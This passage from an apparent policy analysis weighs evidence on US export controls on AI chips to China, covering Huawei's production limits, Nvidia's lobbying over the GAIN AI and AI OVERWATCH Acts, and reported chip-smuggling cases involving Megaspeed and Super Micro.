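| Energy per operation (NVL72 = 1) | 2.5 | 1 |

This comparison influenced American policy. White House officials concluded that the CloudMatrix performed as well as the NVL72, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" of the 910C in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report on the H200 decision. Moolenaar quoted the report in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) and objected that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to get that performance.

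The officials were right about a single system, at least on paper. Its extra power use isn't a serious obstacle, because China has plenty of electricity. But the design also uses a lot of advanced chips, which China is short of. Epoch estimates 430,000 910C chips for 2026, far below a few million.

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems of linked 910C chips. If each has the full 384 chips, 1,000 systems contain 384,000, more than half the number of 910Cs that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei made in 2025. Together they have the peak speed of about 120,000 Blackwells, roughly as many chips as Nvidia sells in a week. The CloudMatrix shows that Huawei can build a competitive machine, but not that it can build enough of them to match American computing power.

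### How the shortage affects Chinese laboratories

Huawei can't meet demand at home. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Ascend supply fell far short of what Chinese customers wanted and urged suppliers to work faster (金角财经, 2026, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*). Price quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because HBM cost more. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200s.

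Other Chinese scientists besides Alibaba's Lin Junyang have described a shortage. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in the December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model. In January 2026, Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu, said the gap with the United States might be widening, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu called production capacity the main bottleneck. Pottinger quoted both. The laboratories' actions are better evidence than such statements.

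DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues also report that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. This is the clearest case of a Chinese lab being delayed by domestic chips. The Information later reported that DeepSeek was using banned Nvidia chips. If true, this suggests that DeepSeek found the alternatives considerably worse.

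DeepSeek's earlier success is harder to interpret. It trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first round of controls. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to 2,000 chips running for 58 days. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in those early controls. The H800 case shows that a badly drawn limit can fail, but not what effect a stricter one would have had.

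In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick that quoted internal Nvidia records, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia staff had also helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through joint work on "algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He argued that this support undermined the controls by letting DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from weaker chips.

DeepSeek wasn't on any American blacklist at the time, as Moolenaar acknowledged, and Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer. The passages he quoted show that a chip sale can bring expert help as well as computing power, though they don't establish how much of the saving came from Nvidia's engineers and how much from DeepSeek's. Estimates based on chip speed leave out that help. Nvidia also benefited. It proposed offering DeepSeek's model to its business customers in a form ready to run on Nvidia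 chips, the kind of gain Huang expects from having Chinese developers on his platform.

Despite the shortage, the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, put the American lead at several months or more in May 2026. That lead seems small given that Nvidia makes about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

The computing power used to train the most advanced models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If a model's quality depended only on computing power, a laboratory with a twenty-fifth of its rival's would be roughly 2.2 years behind, and a laboratory six months behind would have about half its rival's computing power.

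The smuggled and rented chips and the distillation that Anthropic blames may explain part of the difference, and so may Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories bought earlier. The laboratories may also use their computing power more efficiently or devote less of it to serving customers. Tighter controls could set Chinese laboratories back a long way if they are close because they have imported so many Nvidia chips, but would achieve less if the reason is better methods.

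### Whether Chinese buyers stay with Nvidia

Chip sales could keep China dependent on American chips only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them. Beijing warned companies against buying the H20 in 2025 and let in few H200s in 2026. In December 2025, McGuire wrote that the refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. His explanation seemed reasonable, because a country short of computing power has little reason to turn down any chips.

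Events since then count against it. Washington offered the much faster H200, but Beijing still blocked most imports. By late 2026 it seemed more likely that Chinese officials were protecting Chinese chipmakers than holding out for Blackwells. They did let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s in August, which fits a policy of admitting foreign chips where domestic ones aren't good enough and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

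Companies have also avoided relying on one supplier. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and was one of the first buyers of the H200. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, bought 20,000 chips, about 85% of them Chinese.

Nvidia's software is still an advantage. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, years behind, and says Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. But switching is becoming easier. DeepSeek has released software that lets developers use the same commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips, and Huawei designed the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. Chen told Global Times that Ascend and Cambricon chips can already do much of the work of running finished models, though training is harder. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in presenting American pressure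 as futile, so Chen's admission that training is harder is more credible.

Epoch doubts that Huawei can catch up but accepts an important part of Huang's argument. Nvidia improved its software partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed faults. Export controls shift more of that work to Huawei's chips, and Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to share what they learn. Nvidia similarly warned investors in its August 2026 quarterly report that its exclusion from China was helping competitors win customers and developers.

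Sales of Nvidia chips probably keep some Chinese engineers working with CUDA for longer, but there is little sign that they reduce Beijing's determination to replace Nvidia. Too few chips have been sold under licence to show what large, reliable sales would do.

### What caused Huawei's growth

Huang predicted that the controls would give Huawei a protected home market. By October 2026 Xu believed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, although he gave no figures and said that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Huang had said that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The outcome fits Huang's prediction but doesn't show that the American controls caused it.

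China was already trying to replace foreign chips before October 2022. Pottinger cites an estimate that the government has put $145 billion into the industry since 2014, and Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018. Washington began restricting sales to Huawei in 2019, which gave the company a reason to find Chinese suppliers three years before the AI chip controls. The global AI boom would have raised demand for Huawei's Ascend chips under any policy. These causes overlap with the controls, and in 2025 and 2026 Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia also sent customers to Huawei.

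Judging the effect of the chip controls means comparing China today with a China that could have bought Nvidia's chips freely since 2022, which nobody can observe. The controls probably increased demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would otherwise have bought more from Nvidia. But controls on memory and chipmaking machines reduced Huawei's ability to meet that demand.

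The memory controls appear to have greatly reduced Huawei's chip supply. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 instead of about 300,000. They support strict controls, and their calculation assumes that SMIC could have supplied the processors. But even if the effect were much smaller, Huawei would have lost more production to the controls than it has gained so far from serving Nvidia's former customers.

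This is good evidence for controlling memory and chipmaking machines, but it doesn't settle whether Nvidia should sell finished chips. Washington could allow H200 sales and still keep Huawei from getting HBM. The case against the sales rests on the Institute for Progress's point that Huawei can already sell everything it makes.

Huang's claim about Huawei's revenue is also weak in the short run. Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but when memory supply limits production, more customers mostly raise prices and lengthen waits. The extra revenue could help build future memory factories, though the Chinese government is paying for those anyway. His claim about developers is stronger, because subsidies can't easily replace the experience of making chips work for demanding customers.

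Huang also warned that protection at home would strengthen Chinese chipmakers abroad. So far this has hardly happened. Xu said Huawei had no plans for a general expansion overseas while it couldn't supply China. It could happen later, though. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. Huawei might then have enough chips to export, as Huang warned, even if Nvidia had extended its lead in total computing power, which supporters of the controls would cite in their favor.

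### Evidence that would settle more of it

Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, so Huawei's production in 2027 should show whether a memory shortage is holding it back. If output falls or stays level, memory is the main limit, and losing Nvidia as a competitor has done little to raise Huawei's production. If output rises sharply without more smuggled memory, Chinese factories are improving faster than Epoch and SemiAnalysis expect. Researchers could check by taking apart new Ascend chips to see who made the memory, as the analysis firm TechInsights did with the 910C.

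The strongest evidence for Huang's argument would be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, followed by other labs choosing Huawei when they could have bought Nvidia. That would show that the software barrier had fallen, but not whether developers had switched because of American controls or because of instructions from Beijing. Company records of when they began switching would help answer that.

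The uneven sales of 2026 also allow a rough test of whether access to Nvidia chips slows Chinese companies' move to Huawei. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s before most other Chinese companies. If they then spent less on adapting their software to Huawei's Ascend chips than similar companies without H200s, that would suggest the sales slowed the move. The comparison would be imperfect because Beijing chose which companies could import the chips and may have picked those that needed them most.

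To measure the effect on AI itself, researchers would need to know how much computing power Chinese labs use, including chips they rent abroad. Huawei's output and the release dates of Chinese models are poor substitutes for that figure. If the labs' access to Nvidia chips shrank after the November halt and their models then fell further behind, supporters of the controls would have much better evidence. If the gap stayed at several months despite a large fall in computing power, the supporters' central claim would be in doubt.

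## How Nvidia lobbied Congress and the White House

Officials had to decide on chip sales before anyone could measure the effects, so they relied on forecasts about Huawei and Chinese AI. Nvidia tried to persuade them to accept its own forecasts. Its lobbyists went to Congress, Teter dealt with the Commerce Department, and Huang talked to Trump. The company got much of what it asked for in 2025, but a year later Congress was close to passing restrictions that Nvidia had tried to stop.

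### Registered lobbyists and disclosed spending

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. They list the bills they worked on and the agencies they contacted, but give a single total, so a report doesn't show how much a company spent on any one bill. The reports also leave out speeches and interviews. An executive doesn't have to register as a lobbyist unless lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company over three months, so Huang can meet the president several times a year without registering.

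Nvidia spent little on lobbying until 2025. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying and legislation, put its spending since 2015 at $5.31 million, including $3.46 million in the first nine months of 2025. That leaves about $1.85 million for the previous ten years combined. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found that Nvidia's in-house lobbyists reported $4.97 million for all of 2025, with a quarterly high of $1.9 million from July to September.

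The increase is large, but $4.97 million is a tiny sum for Nvidia, which takes in that much about every six minutes at its late 2026 rate of revenue.

Nvidia had five in-house lobbyists in 2025, according to Legis1. They included Ned Finkle, who attacked the AI Diffusion rule; Stewart Barber, who had represented the chipmaker Intel on export controls; David Shahoulian, a former chief counsel of a House Judiciary subcommittee; and Zachary Isakowitz, who had lobbied on supply chains for the Semiconductor Industry Association. Nvidia also hired three outside firms, Tiber Creek, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck and BGR.

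Nvidia also lobbied on subjects other than China, including quantum computing, energy and American chip factories. The fifth lobbyist, Flynn Rico-Johnson, came from the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a leading advocate of antitrust action against technology companies, and first registered to work on AI and competition policy. Nvidia therefore spent no more than its disclosed total on registered lobbying over export controls in 2025, and probably much less.

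### The $10.5 million reported by CBS News

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported a much larger figure, nearly $10.5 million, for a lobbying effort that Teter had helped run to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Part of the effort went through the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group of American chipmakers, where Teter has long been a board member. The article appeared on 1 December 2026, the day before Teter's interview with two House committees.

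The $10.5 million is about twice what Nvidia itself disclosed for 2025. Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, a summary of the CBS report, gives two of its parts. (Despite that title, the article offers no evidence that Mast, the House committee chairman, had anything to do with the lobbying.)

| Part of the total | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's own disclosed spending, 2025 | 4.97 |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025 | 1.8 |
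| Not explained by these filings | about 3.7 |
| Total reported by CBS | nearly 10.5 |

Pritchard could not trace the remaining $3.7 million to any filing. CBS may have counted spending from 2026, or fees that outside firms reported separately. If it added those fees to Nvidia's total, it may have counted some money twice, because companies normally include payments to outside firms in their own reports.

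The association's $1.8 million also covers more than Nvidia's campaign, because the group has many members and lobbies on matters such as federal research funding. The $10.5 million is best understood as an estimate of spending on a wider industry effort that Teter helped direct, and only the $4.97 million as Nvidia's disclosed spending.

Turner also writes that Nvidia's lobbying staff grew from 4 in 2022 to 34. Legis1 lists five in-house lobbyists, which is hard to reconcile with Turner's figure unless most of the 34 worked for outside firms or joined later.

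### Teter and the Semiconductor Industry Association

Teter is Nvidia's top lawyer and oversees its government affairs team, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). Three people with knowledge of his communications told CBS he spoke to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Former officials and colleagues called him a "bulldog" who "steamrolled" policymakers.

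These people are anonymous, and some may have lost arguments to Teter. But he has sworn that he worked on the H200 licence conditions at Kessler's request, which makes frequent contact plausible, at least with the Commerce Department.

The CBS report's headline describes Teter's campaign as "overruling national security concerns", which goes further than this evidence supports. As a company lawyer, Teter could press officials to set those concerns aside, but only the officials could decide to do so.

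According to Turner, the association spent more on lobbying in 2025 than in any earlier year and focused on the Commerce Department. A former association official said Teter had co-opted the group to fight stricter controls. McGuire, who supports those controls, called the association "a very vocal advocate on loosening controls". In March it honoured Lutnick at an event on American leadership in semiconductors.

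Nvidia had good reason to work through the association, because lawmakers may discount a company's request to sell its own product but listen to a request from a whole industry. However, other American chipmakers also sell to China, and the association's head was already objecting to wider controls in January 2025. Teter may have pushed the group to lobby harder without changing its position.

### Huang's access to Trump

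Huang dealt with the president in person. The table sets his best-known contacts with Trump beside what the government did next.

| Date | Contact | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Huang attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Within days, the government tells Nvidia it needs a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | Huang meets Trump at the White House | Days later, the administration says it will grant H20 licences |
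| August 2025 | Trump asks Huang for 20% of H20 revenue, and they settle on 15% | BIS begins issuing licences |
| 3 December 2025 | Huang meets Trump at the White House | Five days later, Trump allows H200 sales |
| September 2026 | Huang attends Trump's state dinner for Xi Jinping | By December, congressional leaders have agreed to new chip restrictions |

Nvidia got what it wanted after three of these five contacts. The timing doesn't show that the contacts caused the decisions, since presidents often meet an executive because they are already considering something that affects the company. Huang had the same kind of access at the April dinner and still lost, which suggests that access alone wasn't enough.

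Huang's presence at the state dinner drew criticism in Congress. On 22 September 2026, before Xi arrived, Elizabeth Warren wrote to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Warren's office also pointed out that Huang had refused to testify in public under oath. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also attended the dinner.

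Nvidia also won political support by promising to manufacture in the United States. Legis1 notes that Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego, Democratic senators from Arizona, where TSMC has large chip factories, celebrated the company's commitment to produce AI supercomputers entirely in the country. Such investments can make legislators friendlier to a company, but their cost doesn't count as lobbying spending.

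### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia's largest fight in Congress in 2025 was over the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the push for the bill, with Warren's support. The Senate added it to its version of the 2026 NDAA, the annual defence bill.

The bill would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. In the Senate's version, an exporter applying for a licence had to certify that it had given American buyers first refusal and had no backlog of American orders. It also couldn't offer the foreign buyer better terms.

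The backlog condition could have stopped sales to China altogether. If Nvidia had 100,000 chips of one type to sell and American companies had ordered 120,000, it could not have certified that it had no backlog, so it could not have exported any of them to China. The condition would have mattered less for older chips such as the H200 if American customers had moved on to Blackwell.

Nvidia argued that the measure would restrict global competition for advanced chips. It also said the measure was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, which carried a Bloomberg report. These objections are in some tension, because if American buyers could always get the chips they wanted, offering them the chips first would have required little more than paperwork from Nvidia. The bill could seriously restrict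 sales only if American buyers wanted chips that would otherwise go abroad.

Nvidia's argument about delay was stronger. A right of first refusal would have let an American company delay an export by considering an offer it didn't intend to accept. Chinese buyers would have had trouble planning a data centre around chips that might go to someone else, and could have turned to Huawei even if most American companies declined the chips.

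Microsoft and Amazon, both among Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which would have given them priority over Chinese competitors for chips. Large companies lobbied on both sides, and each side's position suited its business, so the dispute is harder to describe as corporate money against national security.

The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the measure. The administration was considering H200 sales at the time, and a legal requirement would have limited the sales it could approve, regardless of any agreement with Beijing.

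On 3 December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* reported that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. Huang was in Washington that day. He met Trump and told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI".

The way Congress writes the defence bill helps explain how a measure the Senate had adopted could be dropped. The House and Senate pass different versions, and a small group of leaders negotiates the final text, largely in private. Members then vote on the whole text. An opponent of one provision only has to persuade some of the negotiators, and no senator has to vote publicly to remove it.

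Nvidia's victory was narrower than it first looked. Six weeks later, the BIS rule on the H200 required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, which resembles the bill's backlog condition. In December 2026, Huang told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first. Nvidia and the White House had mainly kept the requirement out of statute, which leaves BIS able to change it in a day without Congress.

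### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, with language backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

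The ban would change little at first, because the administration already keeps Blackwell chips out of China. Its main effect would be to stop the president from reversing that policy. Bessent had raised the possibility of Blackwell sales, but if the bill became law around the end of 2026, no president could allow them before the middle of 2028.

Congress would struggle to block a licence during the 30-day window. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, and if the president vetoed it, each would need a two-thirds majority to override the veto. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one with such a resolution. The Commerce Department would still have to disclose licences before they took effect, which might discourage officials from approving sales they would be embarrassed to defend.

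The language on remote use could matter more to Nvidia than either of these. The company had almost no data-centre revenue left to lose in China, but data centres in Southeast Asia buy its chips and rent them to Chinese customers. If the law ruled out those customers, some data-centre companies would need fewer chips.

### The 2027 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill with broad support from both parties. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the measure included in the Senate's NDAA for 2027, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. According to *Tech* (2026), a press report republished by Banks' office, senators put it into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's leaders agree on before debate, and shortened the proposed Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months.

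The same package included two related bills. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they ship abroad. The technology industry opposed all three. Beijing also denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing was itself restricting imports of Nvidia's chips at the time, so it may have objected more to the limits on chipmaking machines.

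That month, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The administration had not taken a public position on the chip measures.

Nvidia and AMD tried to use that uncertainty. In September, Politico reported that both companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials. They wanted the administration to ask lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills.

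By then China was already a small market for Nvidia. Mills cites a forecast by Bernstein, an investment research firm, that Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. Nvidia could use the forecast to argue that the restrictions were eliminating what remained of its business in China, but Banks could answer that the company had already lost most of its sales there, partly because of Beijing, so a ban on Blackwells would do it little further harm.

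Other opponents objected to putting chip policy into a defence bill at all. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged legislators in November to pass the bill without the chip measures, to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Removing the measures might well have stopped them from becoming law, since a separate bill needs its own time for debate and can fail without holding up the defence budget.

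The White House became involved in late October, when officials gave congressional staff comments on the measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s Next Headache*. The comments did not necessarily mean it supported them, but the administration had worked to remove the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. After Huang resigned amid scandal in November, the Commerce Department also tightened its rules. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described this as the first policy response to the scandal.

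Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying he had signalled support "for the first time". Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, says Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

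As of 4 December, the leaders had not published the final text of the defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it. The AI OVERWATCH Act had still got past the stage at which the GAIN AI Act failed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will very probably pass if it is in the final text.

### Nvidia's defence of its conduct

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists in this town" to fight his bill and press him to drop it. He asked whether Huang now supported the bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports.

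Banks' figure matches Nvidia's disclosed total for 2025, but he treated all of it as spending against his bill. The filings don't support that, because Nvidia also lobbied on antitrust, energy and other matters.

Huang gives a fuller defence in his written testimony, based on Nvidia's promise to comply with whatever the government decides. On this view, Nvidia did what any business may do by telling officials what effects it expected a rule to have and accepting the outcome. The record partly supports this. Nvidia publicly opposed the AI Diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act, disclosed its spending, and stopped H20 shipments when the government required a licence.

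Teter could also say that Kessler came to him about the H200 conditions, and that he refused to pay the 15% share. He would probably have paid if he were willing to do anything for a licence.

These points are a better defense against the charge that Nvidia acted improperly than against the charge that it misled people. Officials who hear from a company every day need its information to be accurate, and Huang's earlier assurances about the Chinese military were more confident than his answers under oath. Nvidia's duty to comply with the rules also doesn't settle whether it should have passed Chinese buyers' requests for lighter conditions to the agencies writing those conditions.

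### How much the lobbying explains

Trump's officials had their own reasons to allow chip sales, including spreading American technology and raising money for the Treasury. Their general dislike of regulation also did not come from Nvidia.

Trade talks with China partly explain the timing of the July reversal. China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals in April 2025, which threatened American manufacturers, and the administration needed something to offer in return. If the H20 licences were part of a deal with Beijing, as Bessent said, the reversal might have happened without Huang's visit to the White House, though he may have helped persuade Trump that the H20 was a minor concession.

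Nvidia also failed to get everything it might have wanted from the Trump administration, even though Huang had the president's attention. Trump had said he was open to selling China a weaker version of the Blackwell, but key members of his Cabinet opposed it, according to TTNews, and the sales didn't happen.

In 2025 Nvidia and the White House both worked against the GAIN AI Act, and it was dropped from the final defence bill. In 2026 Nvidia lobbied against the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the White House didn't publicly oppose it, and congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the defence bill. In this rough comparison, the outcomes follow the administration's position more closely than Nvidia's lobbying. Nvidia's success over Microsoft and Amazon in 2025 also suggests that the administration's position mattered more than lobbying, since those two companies can afford top lobbyists too.

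The comparison is limited because the bills differed and, by late 2026, the scandal had made it politically damaging to be seen helping Nvidia. The scandal can't be the whole explanation, because senators had put the measure into their bill in July, four months before Huang resigned. But they had also put the GAIN AI Act into their bill in 2025, so including the measure in July didn't mean it would survive.

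Nvidia was also lobbying the White House. If Huang and Teter helped shape the administration's position in 2025, crediting the White House with the result understates their influence. Officials made arguments very similar to Huang's and relied on a forecast of Huawei's output that was far too high when they decided on the H200. That error favoured Nvidia, but no public evidence shows that the forecast came from the company.

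Nvidia's influence is easiest to see in details of policy such as the charge on H200 sales and the licence conditions, where there is testimony about who said what to whom. Nvidia more likely reinforced than changed the views of Trump's advisers on the broader question of whether to sell chips to China at all.

Records of Teter's calls and messages with Lutnick could show whether Commerce officials reached their positions before or after hearing Nvidia's. In November, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own, but senators from both parties were due to question Lutnick about Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to Scripps News'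 *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026).

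## Chip smuggling, Megaspeed and Nvidia's checks on its customers

In May 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying for looser controls, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of smugglers getting its AI chips into China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He said the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons, too much for anyone to carry in a backpack. If he was right, Congress had little reason to make chipmakers track their products, and Nvidia could safely sell to fast-growing data-centre companies in Malaysia or Singapore.

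Huang no longer defends that claim. When Tim Scott asked him about smuggling at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he regretted it but added, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes the exchange.

There was already evidence when Huang first spoke. Warren reminded him that the New York Times had reported on chip smuggling on its front page. In late 2024, BIS had also checked on chips shipped to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia knew about those checks, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). In the same month as Huang's remark, BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

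An inquiry isn't proof of smuggling, and Huang may not have known about the request. But at most he could have said that nobody had yet proved that customer had diverted chips.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

A June 2025 CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales and the researchers had only scattered reports of deals to work from.

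Epoch AI later compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has a strong reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, which doesn't enforce American law. The gap of about $3 billion is what one would expect if smugglers had misreported the destination in Malaysia but declared the servers in China.

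Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. China records where goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in Chinese figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysian figures as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. But the method covers only one country and misses any chips that smugglers also hid from Chinese customs. If the full $3 billion was spent on AI servers at about $34,000 per chip, roughly what Megaspeed paid, it would have bought around 90,000 chips.

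The largest figure for a single network comes from The Information. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told the publication that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald (2026) repeats the figure in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* but says it is unclear how much it overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. If all the chips were as fast as an H100, they would provide more than a quarter as much computing power as the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The shipment figures come from two anonymous sources, and no court has tested them.

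These estimates can't be added because they cover different years and may count the same chips. They all indicate that smuggling probably involves tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS report, also thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting chips abroad was generally legal, so his estimate covers both legal and illegal use. If he is right, this supports Anthropic's view that such chips have helped Chinese laboratories keep up.

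### What prosecutors have proved

In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars. The departments issued the statement to defend their handling of Megaspeed and used it to praise their own record, but readers can easily check the number of defendants against court records.

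The best-known cases are at very different stages.

| Case | Allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro Computer, California | Three people conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology | Prosecutors charged all three in March 2026, and one pleaded guilty in October |
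| Aperia, Singapore | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation | He has pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Diverted some of the 136,000 or more chips it bought | Under investigation in both countries, which have established no violation; the company denies smuggling |
| Moonshot AI, China | Rents banned Nvidia servers inside China | The allegation rests on Chinese financing filings, which Moonshot disputes |

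The Hao Global pleas refute the claim that there was no diversion. The company admitted to smuggling that began in 2024 and was still going on the month Huang spoke.

In most of these cases, a little-known company orders servers as if for its own use, false papers hide the real buyer, and someone ships the equipment on to China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. Huang's point about weight is a weak objection here, because a smuggler with convincing papers can send servers as ordinary freight.

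### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro sells data centres servers built with Nvidia's chips. One of the three people charged co-founded the company. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports a guilty plea in October. The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the charges against the others.

According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Grunewald, a company in Bangkok received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. At $34,000 per chip, that is about 74,000 chips. Each chip and its share of the server use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so running them all would take about 100 megawatts. Grunewald also estimates over 100 megawatts, and notes that all of Thailand's data centres have a total capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. A supplier could have spotted the problem by comparing the order with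 the space available to install the servers.

Teter told the House committees that Super Micro was a "great, great American OEM" (original equipment manufacturer). He said of the criminal charges, "I don't know what that case has to do with Nvidia." No prosecutor has accused Nvidia of taking part. But according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter also confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are. If Nvidia could see the Thai buyer, it could have questioned the order, although Teter's general answer doesn't establish that anyone at Nvidia looked at that order.

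The case also changed the politics of smuggling. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote about a week after the indictment.

### How Nvidia took on Megaspeed

Megaspeed installs Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them out, including to Alibaba. Nvidia accepted it as a customer in 2023, when Megaspeed reported no revenue and days after its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company. Teter testified that "the diligence process did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

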